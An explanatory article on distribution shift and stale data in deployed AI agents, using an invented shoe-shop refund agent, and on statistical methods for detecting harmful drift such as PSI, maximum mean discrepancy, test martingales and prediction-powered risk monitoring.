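# Distribution shift in deployed systems and the monitoring of agents that act on stale data

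## What distribution shift and stale data are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Stale data is information that was correct when it was recorded but no longer matches the world. Both problems arise because the world keeps changing after the data is recorded, but they need different fixes, as a small invented example shows.

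An online shoe shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by calling tools, which are programs that read or change something in the outside world. For each request, this agent reads the order record, gets a score from a fraud model, and pays if the score is low. The fraud model learned from two years of past requests, in which new customers who wanted a refund within three days of delivery were usually cheating. Then the shop starts a scheme under which people order three pairs, keep one and return the rest. Honest new customers now often ask for refunds within three days, and the agent refuses them even though every record it reads is accurate, because the pattern the fraud model learned no longer holds.

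Now suppose the rule fits but the agent's data is out of date. A clerk refunds a customer by phone at 10 a.m. The agent works from a copy of the order table that refreshes at 2 a.m. each day, so when the same customer writes in at 3 p.m., the copy still lists the order as not refunded, and the agent pays a second time. Retraining the fraud model would not prevent this, just as a fresher order table would not have helped the honest customers with their three pairs.

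### How the data can shift

A predictive model learns from past cases. Each case has an input, X, which is whatever the system knows about it, and a true outcome, Y, which the field calls the label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of input and outcome occurs, and it splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Here P(X) is how common each kind of input is, P(Y) is how common each outcome is, and the vertical bar means "given". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students know, classifies shifts by which factor changes.

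Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke but not the risk at any given level of smoking, so a model that captured the risk correctly still works. But a straight line fitted to a curve may be accurate only where the old data lay, and covariate shift can move new cases elsewhere.

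Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. The outcomes occur in different proportions, but each outcome still produces the same kind of inputs. Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of ordinary mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message with the phrase is about 95% likely to be spam. If the share of spam falls to 10%, that probability drops to about 69%. P(Y|X) has changed too, but only because the proportions changed, so an engineer who knows the new proportions can correct the spam filter without retraining it.

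In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X), changes. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a reader who loses interest in football and takes up gardening while the mix of articles on a news site stays the same. Any recommendation learned from the reader's old clicks may now be wrong. The shoe shop also has concept drift. It has some covariate shift as well, because quick refund requests became more common.

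Papers define the terms for drift differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y). *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the same definition but separates "virtual" drift, in the inputs, from "real" drift, in the relation between X and Y. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls any change in P(X) covariate drift, and calls it "pure" covariate drift if P(Y|X) stays the same. The narrow meaning of concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), is the most useful to someone running a system because it identifies the change that makes a correct rule wrong.

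Shifts also differ in pace. In the 2026 framework's terms, an abrupt drift replaces one distribution with another at once, as when the shop opens its scheme to everybody on a Monday. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist for a while as the new one takes over case by case. In an incremental drift, a single pattern keeps moving, so there is no clear before and after.

### Why labels arrive late

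Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal these problems, but the outcomes often arrive late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give three typical delays. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a disputed card payment; a subscription service can count a customer as lost only after a period of inactivity; and a loan default shows up months after the lending decision. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats the delay as random, since a label, the recorded outcome, may arrive at any time. Some labels never arrive. An honest customer whom the shoe shop refuses may complain next week, or may buy shoes elsewhere without telling the shop it was wrong.

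Operators therefore monitor the inputs. A drift detector compares recent data with reference data and raises an alarm when they differ. The time between a change and the alarm it causes is the detection delay. A detector can find a change in P(X) without labels, but finding a change in P(Y|X) typically requires them. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which P(Y|X) changes but the distribution of the inputs stays exactly the same. The news reader is an example, since the mix of articles on the site has not changed.

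The 2020 paper on lagged labels nevertheless recommends input shift as an early indicator of concept drift. Leest and colleagues are more skeptical. They write that engineers rely on such measures because labels are missing, even though the measures correlate only weakly with real losses in performance. An alarm on the inputs gives an engineer a reason to investigate, but the size of any loss stays unknown until labels arrive or someone estimates it another way.

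### What causes drift

Distribution shift can occur because the world changes, as it did when the shop's customers took up a new way of buying shoes, or because the system serves different people. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues gives the example of university network traffic, which varies over the year as student groups come and go. The total traffic may change even though each group behaves exactly as before.

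A change in measurement can look the same. Storkey mentions inflation, which changes what a sum of money is worth, and a camera that moves from a bright room to a dark one. A change in coding scheme is another example. If the shoe shop splits the return reason "damaged" into "faulty" and "damaged in transit", the old category shrinks immediately, even though the shoes haven't changed.

Faults in the data feed are harder to tell from real change. Leest and colleagues use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity falls if people listen less, but also if a join between two database tables fails and the software fills the gaps with zeros. The researchers simulated both situations and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without current labels. A method that assumes that the population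 has changed missed the true score by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. A method that assumes that the recording of data has changed missed by 0.41 and 0.05 respectively. When both changes were present, each method did worse than assuming that the score had stayed the same. The right response also depends on the cause. A new population may call for retraining, but retraining on false zeros would build the fault into the next model. A feed can also freeze and deliver yesterday's totals again today, correctly formatted.

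The last cause is the system's own decisions. When the shop's agent refuses a request, the shop often never learns whether the customer was honest, so the next model has outcomes mainly for the requests that the agent approved. If a clerk also overrules refusals for callers who sound sincere, the recorded outcomes make the requests that the agent refuses look safer than they are. Storkey calls this sample selection bias, which means that whether a case is included in the data depends on its outcome. Fraudsters also learn which stories get paid and repeat them, so a type of request that was safe because few people abused it stops being safe.

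### How an agent works, and where its information ages

A fraud model only produces a score, which a person or another system has to act on. An agent can both obtain the score and act on it. Many agents run on the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues described in *ReAct* (2022), in which the language model writes a thought, chooses an action, receives an observation and starts again. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal agent, still builds on this loop. In the shoe shop, a request comes in, and the model reasons that it needs the order and calls the lookup tool. The result is added to the context, the running text that the model works from. The model then reasons again, opens the refund policy, gets the fraud score and finally calls the payment tool. Unlike the model's thoughts, which change only the context, the payment changes somebody's bank account.

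*SemaClaw* describes the loop as able to correct itself, because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can redirect its next thought. But if the agent read a fact an hour ago and does not reread it, it makes no new observation that could show the fact has changed. Such facts can go stale in five places.

The oldest information an agent uses is usually its training data, which end at a cutoff date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of information about later events among the basic limits of language models. If the law on returns changed after the cutoff, the shop's agent may apply the old law.

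Retrieved documents are the usual remedy, but they also go out of date. The same guide gives the probability of an answer as a sum over documents, each weighted by how likely the search is to return it for the question. The formula doesn't include a document's date, so last year's refund policy can outrank this year's if its wording is closer to the question.

A memory note is something an agent saved in an earlier session and may reuse in a later one. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, imagine an assistant that repays a friend for dinner. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the payment account behind it, pays, and saves the account. Later the number passes to another person. At the next request the assistant recalls its note, skips the lookup and sends the money to a stranger. The note accurately recorded what the assistant had seen. Ren and Zhang study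 silent change, a change in the world that sends the system no message, version number or error. They also stress that a stale note can do more harm when an agent acts on it, since the result can be an irreversible payment rather than an outdated sentence. Notes stay accurate for different lengths of time. *STALE* (2026), a test of agents' memories, distinguishes a condition that lasts six weeks, whose end can be calculated, from a move to a new city, which should hold for years.

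Tool results from earlier in the same task can also go out of date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, argue that agents by default act as if nothing has changed between messages, however long the pause. How much this matters depends on how quickly the facts change. The researchers classify situations as slow, such as published regulations; medium, such as bookings; or fast, such as share prices. They also count needless rechecking as a failure, because looking up the radius of the Earth twice wastes time and money.

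The fifth place is a plan already made. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example in which one agent stores a plan to ship an order and the customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, so its memory is fully up to date. It still ships the order, because the plan was based on the requirement before the cancellation and was not revised afterward.

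### The time between checking and acting

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) splits the age of a fact at the moment of acting into two parts. The freshness gap is the time between the last check of the fact and the decision based on it. The execution gap is the time between the decision and the action that carries it out. The shop's order table last matched the payment ledger at two in the morning and the agent decided at three in the afternoon, so the freshness gap was thirteen hours. If the payment then waits in a queue until five, the execution gap adds two more hours.

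Better lookups shorten only the freshness gap. In an example from Merimi and colleagues, an assistant picks a restaurant at 13:05 for a dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a power cut in that district from 19:50. The choice was right when the assistant made it, and no search at 13:05 could have found the notice.

Computer security has an older name for the whole interval between checking a condition and acting on it, time-of-check to time-of-use, or the check-to-use gap. The condition can change during that interval. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to agents. It describes an agent that validates a file or a reply from another service, then uses it after something has modified it. An attacker can cause this deliberately, for instance by swapping a configuration file. The natural defence is a precondition check, which tests just before the act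 whether the facts justifying it still hold. For the shop, this means rereading the payment ledger immediately before sending money. The check shortens the unprotected time but does not eliminate it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their own check still leaves the interval between the last reply and the act unprotected.

Rereading a source helps only if it contains the missing fact. Outdated information was once correct, whereas incomplete information lacks something the decision needs and may always have lacked it. If the shop's order table has lost the column for parcels returned to the warehouse, the agent can read the table every second and still not learn whether the shoes have arrived. Missing data can also look like a real value, as the streaming service's false zeros did. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, make a similar distinction for agents that operate a computer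 screen. An agent misses an event if the evidence disappears before the agent observes it, as when a notification closes too soon. It acts on a stale observation if it uses older evidence when newer evidence was available. To avoid missing events, the agent has to keep observing while the model reasons. Preventing action on stale observations also requires a way for new evidence to change a decision already under way.

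### Origins of the ideas

Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond incremental processing*, used weather to illustrate the difference between noise and drift. A low barometer reading is only sometimes followed by rain, and for months after a volcanic eruption good indicators of rain may become poor ones. Their program, STAGGER, had to determine whether a failed prediction was noise or the start of a drift. In one test they redefined the target concept twice mid-run. Performance dropped immediately both times, and the program then learned the new definition. Learning programs of the 1990s added deliberate forgetting, and some kept old descriptions in case earlier conditions returned. Later work was more statistical. Storkey traces the term "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. A 2006 workshop led to the 2009 volume on dataset shift, whose editors observed that textbook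 methods assumed the data would be identical in training and in use.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Merimi and colleagues assume that a fact changes at a constant rate and derive a limit on how likely it is to still be true when an agent acts on it. The limit follows if that assumption holds, but data are needed to test whether restaurants, prices or phone numbers do change at a constant rate.

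Controlled experiments can isolate a cause. Ren and Zhang run the same tasks with the same model in a world that changes and in one that does not, so the difference in results measures the effect of the change rather than the difficulty of the task. Such control often requires invented material. Merimi and colleagues invented restaurants and news because real logs do not record which news should have changed which decision, and because a model might remember real places from its training. But the experimenters set the frequencies. Exactly half of the decisions in one of their test sets should change, and that proportion does not show how often plans go wrong in ordinary life.

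Estimating how often failures occur requires records of deployed systems, which include actual losses to users. In these records, however, several causes usually change at once, and late labels hide part of the harm. Incident reports show that a failure can happen outside the laboratory, and sometimes give the full chain of events. They cover only what someone noticed and chose to publish, and they seldom give the number of times the same system acted correctly. Surveys of practice record what organisations say they monitor, which may be more than they actually monitor.

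## What statistical theory says about detecting harmful shift

Two samples differ even when nothing has changed, so a drift detector has to test whether the difference between its reference data and the recent data is larger than chance would produce. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) call this the two-sample problem in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution. A type I error is an alarm when nothing has changed, and a type II error is a missed change. The operator chooses the test's level, which is the maximum probability of a type I error, in advance. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when a particular change has happened.

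### Measuring the difference between two samples

Suppose the shoe shop sorts refund requests by order value into low, medium and high. The shares used to be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and this month they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

KS = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of cases at or below x. The old cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and the new ones are 0.4, 0.7 and 1, so the statistic is 0.1. The statistic suits a single continuous quantity, such as the exact order value, because gaps that arise by chance then follow the same distribution whatever the shape of the data. But Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, point out that with categories the critical values depend on the reference shares.

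Banks mostly use the population stability index, which adds up a term for each category:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

| Order value | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 needs no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 needs investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to Lewis, who coined the index's name in 1994, and object that they ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, the index times the number of cases roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are categories. Chance alone would therefore produce an index of 0.063 or more about 21% of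 the time with 50 requests, about 4% with 100, and almost never with 1,000, yet by the rule of thumb an index of 0.063 needs no action in any of these cases.

In their simulations with 50 borrowers, ten equal categories and no shift, the index reached 0.25 in about 24% of samples. With 500 borrowers and a true index value of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 0.03% of samples. They count both results as failures, but 0.1 is well below the threshold, so whether the second is a failure depends on how much harm a shift of that size does. With their own statistic, a bank can choose how much change to tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category, and test whether the real change exceeds it. The tolerance still applies to the mix of borrowers, not to the model's errors.

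The maximum mean discrepancy can compare many features at once. Take any function of a case, average it over each sample and subtract. If the distributions differ, some function will have different averages. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over a chosen class of functions. For the class that Gretton and colleagues use, its square has a simple form:

MMD² = E k(x,x′) − 2 E k(x,y) + E k(y,y′)

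E stands for an average, x and x′ are two independent old cases, y and y′ are two independent new ones, and the kernel k measures how similar two cases are. For the shop, k can be 1 if two requests fall in the same category and 0 otherwise. Two old requests match with probability 0.38, two new ones with probability 0.34, and an old and a new one with probability 0.35, so the squared discrepancy is 0.38 − 2 × 0.35 + 0.34 = 0.02.

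Real applications use kernels that fall off smoothly with distance, and the choice of kernel affects which differences a test can detect. A polynomial kernel of degree two misses every difference between distributions that have the same mean and variance. A Gaussian kernel can detect such differences, for example between a normal distribution and a more sharply peaked one. However, no test can guarantee good power at a fixed sample size without some assumption about the distributions.

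### Why inputs alone cannot reveal concept drift

Two hypothetical versions of the shoe shop each receive 20% of their refund requests within three days of delivery. In the old version, 70% of these quick requests and 5% of the slow ones are fraudulent. In the new version, 5% of both quick and slow requests are fraudulent. In both versions, the agent refuses every quick request and pays every slow one. Its error rate is 10% in the old version (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05) and 23% in the new one (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05).

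P(X) is identical in the two versions, so any detector that reads only the inputs raises an alarm with the same probability in both. If its false alarm rate is 5%, its chance of detecting the change is also 5%, and neither more data nor a better statistic can improve that. Monitoring the model's scores doesn't help either, because a fixed model computes them from the inputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) states that detecting and correcting a shift without new labels is impossible unless one assumes something about how the joint distribution changes.

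Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that locates the problem. For a classifier h, with S for the source (old) data and T for the target (new) data:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|}

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the classifier's error rates on old and new data.
- d₁(D_S, D_T) measures the change in the inputs. It is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one set of inputs.
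- f_S and f_T are the old and new labelling functions, which give the probability of a positive outcome for each input. The last term is their average difference, taken over the old or the new inputs, whichever is smaller.

In the shop, the old error is 0.10, the inputs have not changed, and the labelling functions differ by 0.65 on a fifth of requests. The bound is 0.10 + 0 + 0.13 = 0.23, which equals the new error rate. The whole increase comes from the last term, 0.13, which nobody can compute without new labels. Ben-David and colleagues expect this term to be small in practice. That is reasonable for their example of adapting a spam filter to a new user, since people mostly agree on what spam is, but the term grows under concept drift.

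Engineers cannot estimate d₁ accurately from finite samples, so the paper also gives a version that uses unlabelled data:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

The quantity d̂ is twice the largest change, over all pairs of classifiers of the chosen type, in how often the two disagree between the old sample and the new one. The square root allows for sampling error, where m′ is the size of each unlabelled sample, d is the VC dimension (a measure of how flexible that type of classifier is), and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term λ is the lowest sum of error on old data and error on new data that any single classifier of that type can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier of that type does well on both, and training on old data cannot produce a good one for the new data.

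The best single rule for both versions of the shop is to pay everyone, which is wrong 18% of the time in the old version and 5% in the new. These add up to a λ of 0.23. Without the sampling term, the bound is 0.33, while the true error is 0.23. With a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 unlabelled cases in each sample and δ at 5%, the sampling term adds 0.20. The bound shows what the new error depends on, but it is too loose to use for setting an alarm. Because it is only an upper limit, a large change in the inputs means that harm is possible but doesn't prove that any has occurred.

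### Correcting for shift under extra assumptions

An engineer who assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs may have changed but P(Y|X) has not, can still use old labels to estimate current accuracy. The shop's model was right on 70% of quick requests and 95% of slow ones. If quick requests rise from 20% to 40% of the total, its accuracy should fall from 90% to 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 85%. The general method weights each old labelled case by q(x)/p(x), the current density of such inputs divided by their old density. It fails when new cases have no old counterparts. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note that the weights then have no upper limit and the statistical guarantees typically become uninformative.

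Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. During an outbreak, more patients have pneumonia, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Their method, black-box shift estimation, estimates the new prevalence from the model's predictions alone.

Write p for old probabilities, q for new ones, and ŷ for the model's prediction. The prediction depends on the disease only through the X-ray. If sick patients still produce the same kinds of X-ray, the model still flags the same fraction of them, and likewise for healthy patients. In symbols, q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y), and so:

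q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y)

The hospital can measure p(ŷ|y) on old labelled data and q(ŷ) on new unlabelled data, which leaves q(y) as the only unknown. Suppose the model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and 5% of those without it (its false positive rate). If the prevalence is π, the flagged share is 0.80π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.05 + 0.75π. If the flagged share rises from 12.5% to 20%, the prevalence has risen from 10% to 20%. The hospital can then retrain the model, weighting each old pneumonia case by 2 (0.20/0.10) and every other old case by about 0.89 (0.80/0.90).

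With more than two outcomes, the same calculation becomes a system of linear equations. The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each outcome when each outcome is true. The method needs an invertible matrix and old examples of every outcome that now occurs. It works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, but a weak model makes the answer imprecise. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of 1.3 points in the prevalence. If the sensitivity were 10%, the error in the prevalence would be 20 points.

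The same assumption makes detection easier, because under these conditions the mix of outcomes has changed if and only if the mix of predictions has changed. A hospital can therefore run a two-sample test on the predictions instead of on whole images.

Unlabelled data cannot confirm the label shift assumption. Suppose the prevalence stays at 10% but a new X-ray machine raises the false positive rate from 5% to 13.3%. The flagged share is again 20%, so the method wrongly gives a prevalence of 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that pure label shift is common in medicine, since mutations and partly effective vaccines can change a disease's symptoms while its prevalence is also changing.

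### Estimating accuracy without labels

Many classifiers give a confidence with each prediction. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%. The average confidence of a calibrated classifier therefore estimates its accuracy without labels.

Suppose the shop's model assigns 70% confidence to its verdicts on quick requests and 95% to those on slow ones, matching its old accuracy on each. If quick requests rise to 40% of the total, the average confidence falls from 90% to 85%, the same estimate that reweighting gave. But after the concept drift described above, the model's confidence is no longer calibrated. Its average stays at 90% while the true accuracy drops to 77%, and detecting that drop requires labels.

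Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that purely unsupervised monitoring relies on calibration assumptions that are difficult to validate. They also describe a variant that replaces each unknown loss with a proxy computed from the input and the model. The monitor measures how often the proxy exceeds a threshold and subtracts the rate of false positives on old labelled data. The result is a valid lower limit on the loss if the rate of false positives on new data is no higher than the old rate plus the rate at which the proxy misses large losses on new data. Checking this condition requires labels for the new data, which the monitor does not have.

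### The problem of testing again and again

For some systems, labels arrive after deployment, and the operator can test the error rate directly. But the operator has to repeat the test, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes, 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas ran simulations with a standard lower confidence limit for an average, which should exceed the true average at most 10% of the time. It stayed within that rate when they computed it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as data arrived, up to 1,000 cases, the share of runs in which it exceeded the true average at least once soon passed 10%.

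An operator can divide the error budget among the tests, which gives each of 52 weekly tests a level of about 0.1%. Each test then requires much stronger evidence, so real changes take longer to detect. The division is also stricter than necessary when successive tests reuse the same data, because it ignores the overlap. Sequential methods avoid both problems by accumulating evidence in a single running quantity.

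### Test martingales and Ville's inequality

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain a test martingale as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at its starting value. A large gain is therefore evidence of a change.

In the version they build on, each labelled case gets a strangeness score, such as the distance between the prediction and the true outcome. The p-value of the newest case is the share of all scores, including its own, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the distribution hasn't changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects unusually strange cases bets on small p-values. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, where p is the newest p-value, and this factor averages exactly 1 when the p-values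 are evenly spread. If every p-value is 0.05, a stake of 1 grows to about 125 after 13 cases.

Ville's inequality, published in 1939, limits how often luck can produce such a gain. If M_t is the wealth after t cases and nothing has changed, then for any threshold c:

P(M_t / M_0 ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c

A gambler who stops on reaching 100 times the stake still has an expected wealth equal to the stake, so the probability of ever reaching that level is at most 1 in 100. An operator can therefore check the wealth after every case, indefinitely, with a total false alarm probability of at most 1%.

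Operators who would accept an occasional false alarm in exchange for faster detection can use a variant that in effect starts a new gambler at every time step, so that losses from before the change don't delay the alarm. The guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm instead of the probability that one ever occurs.

### Tracking the model's errors

A martingale of this kind reacts to any change in the scores, including an improvement. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. They track the model's risk, or expected loss (for instance its error rate), and count a shift as harmful if the risk rises by more than a tolerance set in advance.

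Their tool is a confidence sequence. An ordinary confidence interval is reliable at one sample size chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every case, and all the intervals together contain the true value with the stated probability. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper limit U on the old risk from a labelled sample.
2. After each new label, calculate a lower limit L_t on the new risk from the confidence sequence.
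3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the upper limit on the old error and the lower limit on the new error. This guarantee requires the loss to lie within fixed bounds, but it holds however the new data drift. In one simulation, the upper limit calculated from 1,000 old cases was about 2.5 points above the measured error, and the tolerance was 5 points. For a model with a measured error of 10%, the alarm would therefore go off only once the lower limit on the new error passed about 17.5%.

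They also tested the method on artificially distorted images. Among several distortions of handwritten digits, only moving the digits consistently harmed the classifier, although a person would find it the mildest. Fog added to photographs was consistently harmful only at its thickest. All of these distortions change the inputs, so a detector of input changes could correctly flag every one.

When the new data keep drifting, the method tracks the running risk, which is the average over all cases since monitoring began. A long good record can therefore hide a recent failure. If a model has a 10% error rate for 1,000 cases and then 30%, the running risk takes about 333 more cases to pass 15%. After 10,000 good cases, it takes about 3,333. Starting a new test at each time step, as with the gamblers, reduces this delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives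 an expected delay for such a scheme that varies inversely with the increase in loss, so smaller increases take longer to detect.

### Separating harmless from harmful change

*WATCH* also uses martingales, but tries to make them insensitive to harmless covariate shift. It runs two, one of which monitors only the inputs. When that one detects a change, the system estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and reweights the old cases to match. The main martingale then compares each new case with the reweighted old ones. Its null hypothesis is now that P(Y|X) has not changed and that the estimated weights are correct.

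Together, the two monitors give a rough diagnosis. If only the input monitor reacts, the shift is mild and reweighting has corrected for it. If only the main martingale reacts, Prinster and colleagues infer concept drift. If both react, they infer a covariate shift too extreme for reweighting. This last inference can be wrong when both kinds of shift occur together. At the shoe shop, quick requests became more common and also more honest, so both monitors would react and the diagnosis would be a change in the inputs.

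In an experiment on medical spending data, researchers made a harmless change to the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, while the weighted one adapted and raised none.

They also compared how quickly the methods detected harmful concept drift, with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The weighted martingale needed an average of 116 cases on the spending data, 190 on bicycle rentals and 173 on superconductors. Risk tracking based on Podkopaev and Ramdas's method needed 537, 603 and 803. Unweighted martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so the weights reduce needless alarms but don't speed up detection. Much of the advantage over risk tracking disappears under the looser guarantee, which allows one false alarm every 20,000 cases on average.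 The delays were then 102, 156 and 143 cases for the weighted martingale and 111, 154 and 193 for risk tracking. All these figures count labelled cases, so in a fraud system the time each investigation takes would add to the delay.

Early versions of the paper contained an error in the theorem behind the false alarm guarantee. The guarantee requires the p-values to be independent, but a counterexample with three observations shows that they can be dependent. The corrected theorem assumes that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. The null hypothesis in the experiments already satisfies this condition, so their results remain valid.

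### Monitoring with a few true labels

Zhang and colleagues address the shortage of labels with prediction-powered risk monitoring. A second model, or the deployed model itself, supplies synthetic labels for the many cases without true ones. A few true labels then correct the second model's mistakes. At each time step, the estimated risk is:

η × (loss on unlabelled cases, by synthetic labels) + (loss on labelled cases, by true labels) − η × (loss on labelled cases, by synthetic labels)

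The number η sets how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Suppose η = 1 and the synthetic labels imply a 12% error rate on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they imply 10%, while the true labels give 18%. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by 8 percentage points on the labelled cases, and adding this to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 20%. Estimates corrected this way are right on average, however bad the second model is. The rest of the procedure follows Podkopaev and Ramdas, with a confidence sequence and an alarm threshold.

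The guarantee requires a loss within fixed bounds and at least one true label at each time step. The labelled and unlabelled cases must also come from the same distribution, which is hard for the shoe shop to ensure because it learns outcomes mainly for requests it approved. The proposed fallback for steps without any true label is the unsupervised proxy, which again relies on an untestable assumption.

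In the experiments, each time step typically had one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In an image task with slowly increasing noise, the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised its alarm at about step 760, and risk tracking with true labels alone did so at about step 800. The unsupervised method raised no alarm. In another task, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and the risk crossed the limit at step 280. The new method raised its alarm at about step 500, and tracking with true labels alone did so at about step 530. The average alarm time fell from 509 steps when a small open model supplied the labels to 450 when GPT-4.1 did. The new method was also faster on average in a simulated radio link, where known test signals served as labels.

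Synthetic labels shortened the detection delay modestly, from 200 steps to 160 in the image task and from 250 to 220 in the language task. The shorter image delay still covers about 2,560 cases. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. Synthetic labels can also slow detection, because they widen the range of values the estimate can take. They help only if the second model is accurate enough to outweigh this effect, so the researchers adjust η from past data.

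### When the model changes the data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies shift caused by the model itself, when its predictions change the data by which it is later judged. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts likewise change which roads people take.

To describe this, they write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

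PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case, consisting of an input and its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a cycle in which engineers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the distribution. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

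A biased coin shows the difference between a stable prediction and an optimal one. Suppose that, for one kind of input, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published prediction exceeds 50%. The engineer starts with a prediction of 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%. Retraining gives a prediction of 74%, which raises the chance to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%. That prediction is stable because it matches the outcomes it produces. The optimal prediction, which minimizes expected squared error, is 83.3%, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Its error is 0.183, against 0.188 at the stable point, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A low error rate can therefore partly reflect the model's influence on people rather than how well it captures their behavior.

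The choice of reference data affects whether a detector finds a shift. A detector that compares current outcomes with those from before the launch finds a lasting shift from 70% to 75%. One that uses data collected under the stable model as its reference finds no shift, even though the model is still influencing outcomes.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data, and if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount). If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) summarises the standard results as requiring the data's sensitivity to the model to be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

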